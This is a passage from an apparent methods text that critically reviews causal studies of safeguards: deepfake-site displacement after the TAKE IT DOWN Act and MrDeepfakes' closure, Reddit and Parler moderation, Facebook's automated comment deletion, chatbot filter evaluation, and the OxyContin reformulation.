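Outsiders now have less access than the researchers did, because Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Until then, anyone with an account could open the researchers' saved lists of pages and download the posts again. CrowdTangle's terms did not allow the researchers to publish the raw posts, so they released their code and processed data. Critics can still fit a different model to those data, but they can no longer use CrowdTangle to rebuild the sample or study a later policy in the same way.

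## The closure of MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, whether genuine or AI-generated. President Trump had already said he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, shut down. Deepfake pornography is sexual images and videos of real people made with AI and without their consent. Trump signed the act on 19 May.

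The closure and the Act are not safeguards, but both reached every user at once. They also raise the question, which Facebook's removals left open, of whether the abuse stopped or moved. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines this on three other sites. Its donor pool was much larger than any the Facebook researchers could have found, because a pornography forum has dozens of sections that are not about deepfakes.

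### Other pornography as the donor pool

The three sites are the anonymous forum 4chan and two pornography sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. The treated units are the sections where deepfakes concentrate. Website A has one subforum for deepfakes, which allows only pictures of adults with some public profile. On Website B, uploaders tag their own posts, and the tags "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities" count as treated. On 4chan, the treated unit is the Adult Requests board, where people ask others to find or make sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from that board and classified 86 percent as requests for deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

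They counted the posts in every section for each of the 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025. On Websites A and B they also counted newly active contributors, people who had not posted in the previous two months. For each deepfake section they built a synthetic control from the other sections of the same site, matched it on the weeks before 28 April, and averaged the gap between the section and its control over the 23 weeks from that date. For the placebo test across donors, they ranked the sections by the ratio of the mean squared gap after 28 April to the mean squared gap before it. For posts on Website A this ratio is 79, so the typical gap was about nine times (the square root of 79) as large after 28 April as before.

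Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ranked the donor sections after dropping those that had almost no activity, had data for fewer than 80 percent of the weeks, or had a squared error before 28 April more than five times that of the treated section. The last rule makes the test stricter. A badly matched donor has large gaps both before and after that date, so it rarely ranks high, and keeping it would make the treated section's first place look rarer. On Website A the filters left 27 of 32 sections, which raised the lowest possible p-value from 1/32 to 1/27.

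Using donors from the same site helps account for site-wide disruptions. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the House vote. A gap in the data at that point would have caused problems for an interrupted time series, but the outage stopped posting on every board at once, so the synthetic control fell and recovered too.

| Series | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
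|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

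Some of these gaps are large compared with the average number of weekly posts over the whole period, which was roughly 1,500 for Website A's subforum, 900 for the "AI-generated" tag and 10,000 for the 4chan board. The 4chan result is the weakest statistically. With nine donors, its p-value could not have been lower than 0.1, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count any result with the lowest possible p-value as significant. That seems too generous, since a board picked at random would rank first one time in ten.

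They conclude that the Act and the closure redistributed deepfake activity instead of suppressing it, and they write that the Act's passage caused the increases on Website B and 4chan. The rankings show only that several deepfake sections diverged from their synthetic controls in mid-2025 by more than any other section of the same site did.

### Tags and requests

Counts of posts do not depend on anyone reporting them, which removes one of the usual problems with abuse data. They do depend on how people label what they upload. On Website B, a cautious uploader could stop using "Fakes" or "Celebrities" after the vote and tag the same picture only as "AI-generated". Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The numbers leave room for it, because the shortfall of 65 posts a week under "Celebrities" is nearly two thirds of the gain under "AI-generated". (A post can carry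 several tags, so the gaps don't add up to a total for the site.)

The "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new, so part of its growth may come from uploaders getting used to it. It presumably also covers pictures of people who don't exist, which are not the abuse in question. The two tags that refer more directly to real people showed no significant change. They should have risen if many makers of celebrity deepfakes had moved to Website B and labelled their work as before.

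The 4chan count covers every post on the board, including replies, thanks and arguments. The 86 percent comes from a single sample of opening posts across the whole period, so it can't show whether the extra posts after April were requests. A request also doesn't always lead to an image. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied a different 4chan board between June and November 2025 and found that only 3.7 percent of requests received a reply with media or a resource. Its automated labels miss some replies, and the Adult Requests board may well be more responsive. People also ask more often when supply falls, so a rise in requests could even mean that the closure had made deepfakes harder to get.

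### A rise that began before the vote

On Website A, the deepfake subforum began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote, and the gap was clear by mid-April. The closure of MrDeepfakes is unlikely to explain this early divergence. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the notice on the MrDeepfakes homepage, which attributed the closure to the loss of a "critical service provider" and of data. Unless users knew of the trouble long in advance, they had no reason to leave in March. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the Act.

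Anticipation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act may explain the early rise on Website A, since the Senate had passed the bill in February. Another possible explanation is the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires sites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom's deadline for the first risk assessments was 16 March 2025, within days of the break on Website A. But 4chan and Website B were subject to the same law and showed no comparable early rise, although Ofcom has since sent formal notices to both. The 4chan outage could also have sent some people to Website A in the two weeks before the vote.

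Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked for anticipation by backdating the start to 16 March. The average gap in posts hardly changed, from 737 to 763 a week, and the gap in contributors went from 111 to 103. However, the ratio of squared errors rose from 79 to 635 for posts and from 26 to 202 for contributors. These higher ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because backdating moves the weeks in which the two lines were already separating out of the "before" period, where they had inflated the denominator, and into the numerator. The backdated version also has only about 19 weeks to match, with more donors than weeks, so a very close fit is easier to get by luck.

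The check shows that the result on Website A does not depend on using 28 April as the start date. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say that it can't identify the cause, because all the candidate causes affected the same sections, and the vote and the closure were a week apart in data that are weekly.

To separate the effects of these events, a researcher would need sections that only some of them affected. The Act covers genuine intimate images as well as synthetic ones, whereas MrDeepfakes was a site for altered images. A section for leaked genuine pictures would therefore have been exposed to the Act but hardly at all to the closure. The analysis may already include such sections as controls, because Website B's donors include categories for voyeuristic pictures, many of which people presumably took or posted without consent. If the Act deterred some of those uploaders, it lowered the synthetic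 control, and the deepfake sections would appear to gain even if nothing had happened to them.

### Better generators

The most serious rival explanation is that making deepfakes got easier during 2025. That would increase posts in the AI sections without affecting most of the donors, the same pattern displacement would produce. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), video generators that anyone can download crossed a threshold in 2025 much like the one image generators crossed in 2022. A new capability can change the volume of abuse without any change in the law, as happened with the surge of Grok edits at the end of 2025.

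Two details in the data from Website A fit this explanation. First, the deepfake subforum ran below its synthetic control in November and December 2024 but above it from March, before anything had happened. It was therefore on a steeper trend, and if that trend continued, the gap would keep widening by itself. Second, the subforum seems to have been growing very fast, while its donors were mostly sections for established kinds of pornography. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro wrote, 72 percent of all the posts it had ever received (75,297 of 104,418) came from the study period. On 4chan, too, the treated board lagged behind its synthetic control before the outage and overtook it afterwards.

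This affects both the claim that the measures failed to suppress deepfakes and the claim that they displaced them. Suppose the counterfactual estimated from the donors for Website A was 1,000 posts a week and the actual figure was 1,737. If better generators alone would have raised the number to 2,000, the Act and the closure together prevented 263 posts a week. If better generators would have raised it only to 1,200, the two events added 537. Data from the donors can't show which case is right, because better generators had little effect on the donors.

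A better donor would be pornography of invented characters made with the same generators. It would gain from every technical improvement, and neither the Act nor the closure concerns it. With data from 2023 and 2024, the researchers could also have tested a placebo date, such as April 2024. If the AI sections diverged just as far from the rest then, the 2025 divergence would need no special explanation.

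Later data from the Adult Requests board also suggest that the MrDeepfakes community did not simply move there. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined about six weeks of posts from early 2026 and classified 56 percent of the deepfakes as showing people who were not celebrities. MrDeepfakes officially allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, though NHPR notes that some private people appeared there too. If the same community had just changed sites, most of the deepfakes on the board should have shown celebrities. Cui and colleagues attribute the shift partly to lower technical barriers and partly to the board's format, in which users request what they want instead of choosing from what producers publish. The study has no comparable measurement from before the closure, so it doesn't show when the shift happened.

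### Too many posts for one closed site

Displacement is also hard to reconcile with how little people posted on MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite totals from an earlier study of the site: 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts, or about 130 posts a week over its seven years. Even if all of those posts had moved to Website A, they would explain less than a fifth of the gap of 737. To explain the whole gap, MrDeepfakes would have to have been more than five times busier at the end than on average, and none of its posts could have moved to 4chan or Website B.

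The gain in contributors is even harder to account for, because MrDeepfakes' own contributors can't have been the main source. A gap of 111 a week over 23 weeks comes to more than 2,500 newly active contributors on Website A, which exceeds the number of people known to have contributed to MrDeepfakes. Some people count twice because they paused for two months and came back, and some who only watched on MrDeepfakes may have started to post elsewhere. Other services tightened their rules in the same months and may have lost users to Website A.

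Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use the same totals differently. They point out that each of the three sites recorded more activity in a year than MrDeepfakes did in its lifetime, and they call this net growth. But the three sites were already large before April, so comparing their size with that of MrDeepfakes doesn't show what the closure changed.

The net effect of the closure is whatever it added elsewhere minus what disappeared with MrDeepfakes, but the study measures only the receiving sites. The loss was probably small in posts but may have been large in views, because MrDeepfakes mattered as an archive that a huge audience could find. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told CBS News that it was the "central node" of this kind of abuse. He expected its users to scatter to less mainstream platforms such as Telegram and doubted that any successor would be as big or as prominent. If he was right,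 the people depicted may have benefited even though the number of posts rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that their counts are a lower bound on the growth in total engagement, but this can't be checked without data on views. They also have no data from Telegram, so they could have missed displacement there.

The closest available audience figure is for sites used to make deepfakes. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites for undressing people in photographs received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Demand evidently did not collapse, but there is no counterfactual to compare the figure with, and it excludes people who make images on their own computers.

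The study window also closed before most of the Act had taken effect. The criminal ban applied from May 2025, but Medeiros and colleagues note that platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the required process for removing images on request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on the three sites, as one would expect before that duty began. Their results therefore concern a new law with little enforcement so far. In June 2026, US, French and Italian authorities seized two deepfake sites in an operation under the Act, according to OECD's *US and International Authorities Seize Deepfake Porn Sites Targeting Famous Women* (2026). An evaluation of that operation could measure the effect of enforcement, and the gap of more than a year would help separate that effect from those of the events of spring 2025.

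### Civitai's ban and the models that moved

In the month MrDeepfakes closed, Civitai, a site where users share AI image models, banned models made to reproduce real people. Wagner and Cetinic had counted 33,804 such models there in January (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). The company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

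The ban is another event inside the synthetic control study's window, and the direction of its effect is unclear. It could have reduced deepfakes by removing models people used to make them, or it could have sent people without a model to 4chan to ask for help. The ban also had no single start date. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that Civitai had already barred paid requests for real people in August 2024, but such requests continued. The company extended the stricter policy to the whole site only in May 2025.

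Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other resources on 4chan spiked briefly in July and August 2025, and they suggest that this could be displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no baseline. The apparent spike might be the ordinary level of the spring, or the end of a larger spike. A comment from July is stronger evidence that attackers adapted, though it comes from only one user, who wrote that users had to make new private models because Civitai had banned the old ones.

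The evidence of where some of the models went is much firmer. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the models that Civitai deleted, at least 50,000, with a digital fingerprint for each file. A reporter used the list to search for copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models, often under meaningless names, to Hugging Face, a general platform for sharing AI models. They had organized the effort in a chat group that formed when Civitai first signalled the change.

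Establishing this movement requires no counterfactual, because the same file disappeared from one site and turned up on another. Neither better generators nor a change of labels can explain that. About a tenth of the deleted models had moved this way, which is a minimum because the reporter could not count copies on private computers or in closed groups. A large share of deleted models may survive somewhere. Cui and colleagues examined an archive site that supplied nearly all the explicit models shared on the 4chan board. They found that the original hosts had deleted 63 percent of these models at least once, but that all were still available for download.

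Tracing files shows that the models survived, but not how many people used them afterwards. A model that was easy to find on Civitai probably gets fewer downloads on Hugging Face under a name like "Test model", so the ban may have reduced use considerably even though thousands of copies remained. Download counts from both sites, before and after the ban, would show how much use moved with the files. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the re-uploaded models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a later study in which AI Forensics still found tools for sexual deepfakes on the platform.

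Researchers could trace the people who posted on MrDeepfakes in a similar way. Other researchers collected data from the site before it closed, and Websites A and B show usernames. If the same usernames or videos began to appear on Website A in the weeks after 5 May, that would be direct evidence of displacement, and the number of matches would give a minimum estimate of its size.

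## Reddit, Parler and Facebook comments: three sources of a comparison group

Researchers can also use usernames to track what people do on the same platform after a ban. On 29 June 2020 the discussion site Reddit closed about 2,000 of its communities over hate speech and toxicity. Their members could still post elsewhere on Reddit, so researchers could compare them with users whose communities stayed open. For other measures, researchers have taken the comparison group from a different platform or from comments that narrowly escaped deletion.

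### Reddit users whose communities survived

In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) followed 16,540 regular members of 15 of the most popular banned subreddits. Their comparison group was about 17,000 users of three large general subreddits, r/askreddit, r/worldnews and r/politics, who had not posted in the banned ones. They collected what both groups wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, and used a classifier to score the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1.

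After the ban, 15.6 percent of the members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with about 2 percent of the comparison group. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, though some of those who stopped may just have switched to new accounts. Among the members who stayed, average toxicity fell by 4.1 percent, from 0.147 to 0.141, while in the comparison group it hardly changed, from 0.120 to 0.119.

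The members who left had been more toxic than the rest, at 0.167, so their departure would have lowered the average even if nobody's behavior had changed. The average fell by 0.009, from 0.150 for all members before the ban to 0.141 for those still posting afterwards, and a third of that fall came from the leavers dropping out. Cima and colleagues compare the same people before and after, so they don't count that third as an effect of the ban.

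But their estimate then describes only people who chose to stay, and the ban influenced that choice. If the members who were about to become angrier were also the most likely to leave, those who stayed would look calmer than the whole membership would have been. If those who left had instead stayed and become more toxic by about 0.03, a fifth of their earlier level, the average toxicity over all members would not have fallen. The data don't include what the people who left wrote on other sites.

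The choice of comparison group is another weak point. Smaller subreddits would have resembled the banned ones more closely, but they often shared members with them or grew because of the ban, as r/donaldtrump did. The large subreddits were less affected by the ban but are also less similar to the banned ones. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that the George Floyd protests and the pandemic may have affected behaviour in 2020. These events probably did not affect members of r/The_Donald and readers of r/askreddit equally.

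Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The average for r/consumeproduct members who stayed rose from 0.158 to 0.160, yet the estimated effect for them is a fall of 0.009. The regression may weight users differently from the simple averages. Discrepancies of this size matter because the overall effect is only 0.006, and the departures are much firmer evidence than the change in tone.

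Reddit also has a milder measure, the quarantine, which puts a subreddit behind a warning page and removes it from search results and recommendations. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community, in September 2018 and of r/The_Donald in June 2019. They ran an ITS analysis on each and, as a placebo test, repeated it on 100 other subreddits where many of the same people posted.

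The number of new users fell by 79.5 percent in r/TheRedPill and 58 percent in r/The_Donald, more than in the comparison subreddits. Posting halved in r/TheRedPill but not in r/The_Donald. The rate of misogynistic words in r/TheRedPill and of racist words in r/The_Donald did not change, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that existing users behaved as before. That is plausible, but they measured all posts in each subreddit rather than the posts of a fixed set of people. If the milder members of r/TheRedPill left and the others toned down their language, the rate of misogynistic words could stay the same.

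The number of new users also fell significantly in 89 of the 100 comparison subreddits for r/TheRedPill and in 63 of the 100 for r/The_Donald. A trend across Reddit may have caused this, and the comparison removes such a trend. But the quarantines may also have reduced activity in the comparison subreddits, because they shared members with the quarantined ones. In that case the comparison understates the effect. There was little sign that users moved their activity to the comparison subreddits, since posting rose significantly in only 9 of the 100 chosen for r/The_Donald.

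### Parler compared with Twitter

If a platform changes its rules for everyone, the comparison group may have to come from another platform. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had very permissive rules until January 2021. After the attack on the US Capitol that month, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler came back about a month later with stricter rules, especially on hate speech.

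*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2023) compared Parler posts from before and after the outage with tweets from the same periods. Google's Perspective tool scored the posts from 0 to 1 for toxicity and five related qualities, such as insults and threats. Before the outage, Parler's toxicity score was 0.106 higher than Twitter's. The estimated fall, using difference-in-differences, was 0.081, which would close about three quarters of the gap. The other five scores fell too. An earlier version of the study, which used interrupted time series analysis, found a lasting fall in severe toxicity but no change of trend in milder threats and insults.

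The biggest problem is that the outage may have changed who was posting. The posts from before it come from a random sample of four million accounts, but Kumarswamy and colleagues could retrieve later posts from only 432,654 of these. Some of the other users had deleted their accounts or changed their usernames, and many may never have been very active. Parler estimated that it had 700,000 to 1 million active users in early 2022, so it had probably not lost nine tenths of its active users. Still, a month offline and the loss of the app would have driven away casual users, and some of the angriest may have moved to Gab or Telegram.

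If the people who came back had always scored 0.081 below the Parler average, the whole estimated effect could have appeared without anyone changing how they wrote. Calculating the earlier average for the same 432,654 accounts, as Cima and colleagues did for Reddit users who stayed, would fix this problem. It would still not separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of the outage, the loss of the app or the aftermath of the Capitol attack. It also would not show whether people wrote fewer toxic posts or Parler deleted more of them.

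Kumarswamy and colleagues assume that Twitter made no policy changes in this period, but it banned Donald Trump in 2021, as Cima and colleagues mention. Insults on Twitter rose by 0.008 after January, and identity attacks rose as well. If something specific to Twitter caused these increases, subtracting them overstates the benefit of Parler's new rules. The error would be small for insults, because the estimated effect on Parler is a fall of 0.082, about ten times as large as Twitter's rise. A more serious concern is that Parler's users had been much more involved in the disputed election than the average Twitter user. Their language might have softened more than that of Twitter users once the election was over, even under the old rules.

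### Users moderated at their worst moment

Another option is to compare the moderated users with their own earlier behaviour instead of with a separate group. This runs into regression to the mean, as with the spike in Grok's edits, because part of what makes a measurement extreme is temporary. Suppose someone breaks the rules in one in 20 comments on a normal day and in one in four when angry. Moderators are most likely to catch this person on an angry day. A week later the rate is back to one in 20, whether or not the moderators did anything.

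*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) shows this pattern in r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The study compares each user's ten comments before a removed comment with the ten after the removal, across 2,752 removals. The share of comments that broke the rules rose before the removed comment and was lower after the removal. Users also swore less, posted more often and won more approval. An ITS analysis would count all of these changes as effects of moderation, but users may simply have calmed down.

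Srinivasan and colleagues separate the two explanations by using the time moderators take to respond, which was more than two hours in about 40 percent of cases. Suppose Anna and Ben each post a comment that breaks the rules. Moderators remove Anna's after two hours and Ben's after three, and both keep commenting in the meantime. At the two-hour mark, both have lost their temper and had the same time to cool off, but only Anna has had a comment removed. The estimated effect is the change in Anna's behaviour from before that mark to after it, minus the change in Ben's.

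This "delayed feedback" design confirmed that removal reduced rule-breaking, both in the thread where the removal happened (1,139 matched pairs) and in other threads (775 pairs). It found no convincing effect on swearing, success in changing minds or approval from other users, although ITS had shown improvements in all three. The design can't be used to estimate effects on how often people comment.

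The comparison uses only one comment before and one after the removal, so it could easily miss a modest or slower change. It also works only if the delay is unrelated to how the user was going to behave. If moderators deal with the worst offenders first, Anna and Ben are not comparable. Like the Reddit ban study, it excludes people who left or switched accounts. Srinivasan and colleagues found that users left r/ChangeMyView somewhat more often after a removal than after other comments.

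### Facebook comments just above and just below a cut-off

An automated filter acts immediately, so there is no delay to use for a comparison. But it usually acts on a score, and the cut-off for that score allows another comparison, between cases on either side of it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this to study 412 million public Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier gave each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one cut-off, Facebook hid the comment from the default view, and above a higher one, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter.

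With a deletion cut-off of 0.90, for example, a comment that scores 0.901 is hardly different from one that scores 0.899, but Facebook is much more likely to delete it. If later behaviour jumps at exactly the cut-off, deletion is the likely cause. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The filter applies to everyone on Facebook, but it does not delete every comment, so there is still a comparison group.

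The design here is "fuzzy" because the cut-off doesn't settle every case. Facebook may delete a comment below it after users complain, and other systems may spare one above it. The analyst therefore scales up the jump in behaviour:

effect of deletion = jump in the later outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the probability of deletion at the cut-off

If the probability of deletion rises from 20 to 70 percent at the cut-off and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, the effect of a deletion is −0.06 / 0.5 = −0.12 violations. This estimate applies to comments whose deletion depended on which side of the cut-off they fell. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated the jumps by fitting lines on each side of the cut-off, with more weight on comments closer to it.

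| Outcome after the comment | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Author's violations, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Author's comments, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Author's violations, 28 days | Not stated | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
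| Author's comments, 28 days | Not stated | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |

The thread figures are for threads with at most 20 comments before the one in question, and the author figures are for people with no recent violations. A violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

In short threads, deletion prevented more than half of the later violations. The effect was almost as large (−0.88) excluding the original author's comments, so other people also broke the rules less. Much of the drop in violations occurred because the number of comments fell by nearly half. The share of comments that broke the rules also fell, from about 5.4 to 3.8 percent. In longer threads, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether deletion had an effect.

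Users whose comments were deleted soon returned to posting at about their usual rate, but the reduction in violations remained. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe this effect as long-lasting. However, the 28-day figure includes the first week, when about 60 percent of the reduction occurred. Deletion seems to have had most of its effect early, with no later rebound. The 28-day figure also comes from a smaller group of users, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the first-week figure.

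The design's main assumption is that people can't choose which side of the cut-off their comments land on. If users could see the score and reword a comment until it passed, the comments just below the cut-off would come disproportionately from determined rule-breakers. Scores would also pile up there, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no pile-up. They also ran a placebo test on behaviour before the comment, which deletion couldn't have affected, and found no significant jumps at the cut-off.

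A remaining weakness of the Facebook study is that it measured violations by counting comments that Facebook hid or deleted. A user who learned to make threats in words the classifier missed would therefore appear to have reformed. Having people label a random sample of later comments would reveal this kind of attacker adaptation.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to comments scoring near the cut-off, not to unmistakable threats, which score far higher. Comments just below the deletion cut-off were usually hidden, so the estimate compares deleting with hiding, not with doing nothing. At the lower cut-off, hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

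The design also doesn't measure the overall effect of having the system. If people write more carefully because they know that Facebook deletes threats, they do so on both sides of the cut-off, so comparing the two sides doesn't capture this effect. It also misses the effect of people leaving Facebook because of its moderation. A developer that wants to know what changed when it launched a filter needs a different comparison, for example from a deliberately staged release.

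### What an AI developer's filter would need

The threshold design could still measure how a block affects a chatbot user's later behaviour. The developer would have to log the score of every request, including those the filter let through, and keep the cut-off fixed during the study, or at least record every change. If the developer lowered the cut-off whenever abuse rose, the filter would treat requests with the same score differently in high-abuse and low-abuse weeks, and pooling data from those weeks could give a misleading estimate.

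Retries are a bigger problem with chatbots than on Facebook. A chatbot user who gets a refusal can reword the request within seconds and stop as soon as it gets through. In an analysis of all requests, persistent misusers would then be concentrated just below the cut-off. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed only each user's first comment near the cut-off, and a developer could do the same with requests, counting later attempts as part of the outcome. But this wouldn't work for users who had learned from earlier refusals how to stay just below the cut-off.

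The outcome also has to be something the developer can track after the block. Harmful output from the blocked request won't work, because the block prevents it. The developer could count harmful requests from the same account over the next month, with reviewers judging a sample of requests whether or not the filter caught them. Someone who opens a new account or moves to an open-weight model would look like a success, so the developer should also report how many accounts became inactive on each side of the cut-off. If blocked users leave more often, the users who remain on each side are no longer comparable, which is the same problem as measuring toxicity only among the Reddit users who stayed.

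The method also needs many cases close to the cut-off. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 162,149 authors for their seven-day estimates. A filter for spam or sexual images might produce numbers like that, but a filter for weapons requests probably wouldn't.

### Data that outsiders can still use

Outsiders can't run the threshold design on a company's filter because they don't see the scores, and they also have less access to other platform data than they had a few years ago. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-API" era in which platforms have cut back the interfaces that researchers used to collect posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but the database holds only details such as the type of violation, not the moderated content or what users did before and after.

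Cerulli and colleagues have assembled a partial substitute from existing archives. Their dataset covers 25 moderation measures on Reddit between 2015 and 2023, with 38.7 million messages from 339,125 users, generally from the three months before and after each measure. For two bans, it also follows users with matching usernames to Voat, a similar site, so researchers can observe displacement directly. The dataset has no control groups, so researchers who want a causal estimate have to find their own.

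A simple before-and-after comparison of these data would be misleading, because they include only people who had posted at least ten messages in the community in the three months before the measure. Some of them would have lost interest anyway, and the data exclude newcomers. The dataset shows 21 percent fewer comments after the quarantine of r/The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted everyone's posts over a longer period, allowed for the existing trend and estimated a rise of about 4 percent.

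## The reformulation of OxyContin, 2010

A safeguard that reaches everyone still affects some groups much more than others, because those groups had misused the product more. Researchers can use that difference in place of an untreated group. The best-known example involves the painkiller OxyContin. Its tablets release the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours, so each one contains a large dose. People who crushed the original tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it across the United States with a tablet that turns gummy when crushed.

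Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, report that Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August and began shipping the new ones on 9 August, without public notice. The price stayed the same. Few users could have stocked up in advance, so anticipation is a minor concern. According to Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Purdue faced an expiring patent and regulators worried about years of growing misuse. It wasn't reacting to a sudden spike in misuse, as xAI was with Grok.

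### Less snorting and injecting

*Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023) uses 66,897 questionnaires from adults assessed for drug problems at treatment centres and other sites in ten states. The adults reported which opioids they had abused in the previous 30 days, and how. The study applies interrupted time series (ITS) analysis to the two years before the switch and the four years after it, leaving out the second half of 2010, when pharmacies were still using up their stock of the old tablets.

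The share of people who reported snorting or injecting OxyContin was 52 percent lower in the first quarter after this gap than in the last quarter before it. The average share for the whole period after the gap was 31 percent lower than the average before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 47 percent. The difference suggests that this kind of abuse was rising before the switch, partly rebounded after it, or both.

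Purdue paid for the study, and one of the authors worked there at the time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, had required the study and was consulted on its design.

The study also tracked three groups of comparator opioids, none of which showed as early or as large a fall in abuse as OxyContin. A general decline in opioid abuse is therefore an unlikely explanation. Abuse per dispensed tablet rose in one group, but that group included oxymorphone and fast-acting oxycodone, obvious replacements for someone who could no longer crush OxyContin. Part of the rise may come from people switching from OxyContin, in which case subtracting it from the change in OxyContin abuse would exaggerate the benefit. The fall in OxyContin abuse is large enough to be convincing without this adjustment.

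In 2020 the FDA reviewed this study with three others it had required. Its staff found "fairly compelling" evidence that the new tablet reduced snorting and injecting, mainly among people with advanced addictions, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. They did not find robust evidence that OxyContin abuse fell meaningfully overall. Edney (2020) reports that oral abuse rose slightly, which is plausible because the new tablet does not stop people from swallowing too many.

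The FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 7 that snorting and injecting had meaningfully declined, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But they overwhelmingly concluded that the data did not show a fall in overall abuse or overdoses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). One difficulty was that overdoses often involve several drugs.

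### States with more and less OxyContin misuse

National trends can't show whether the new tablet affected overdoses, because many other drug policies changed around 2010. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. Where more people had misused OxyContin, the new tablet should have had a larger effect, good or bad. The simplest version of their model is

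Y_st = a_s + g_t + d·(Exposure_s × Post_t) + e_st

- Y_st is the outcome in state s and year t, such as heroin deaths per 100,000 people.
- a_s is a constant for each state, which accounts for lasting differences between states.
- g_t is a constant for each year, which accounts for anything that changed equally in all states.
- Exposure_s is the percentage of people in the state who misused OxyContin in a given year, averaged over 2004 to 2009. It ranged from 0.26 in Illinois to 1.15 in Rhode Island.
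- Post_t is 0 up to 2010 and 1 from 2011.
- d is the extra change in the outcome for each additional percentage point of exposure.
- e_st is the error term.

This is difference-in-differences with degrees of treatment instead of a treated and an untreated group. Alpert and colleagues also estimate a separate d for each year and fit a version of the model in which the effect can grow over time.

For each extra percentage point of exposure in a state, OxyContin misuse fell by 0.8 percentage points more between 2008–09 and 2012–13, and heroin deaths rose by 2.5 more per 100,000 people by 2013. Rhode Island's exposure was 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, so the model implies about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than it would have had with Illinois's exposure. The national heroin death rate in 2010 was only about 1 per 100,000.

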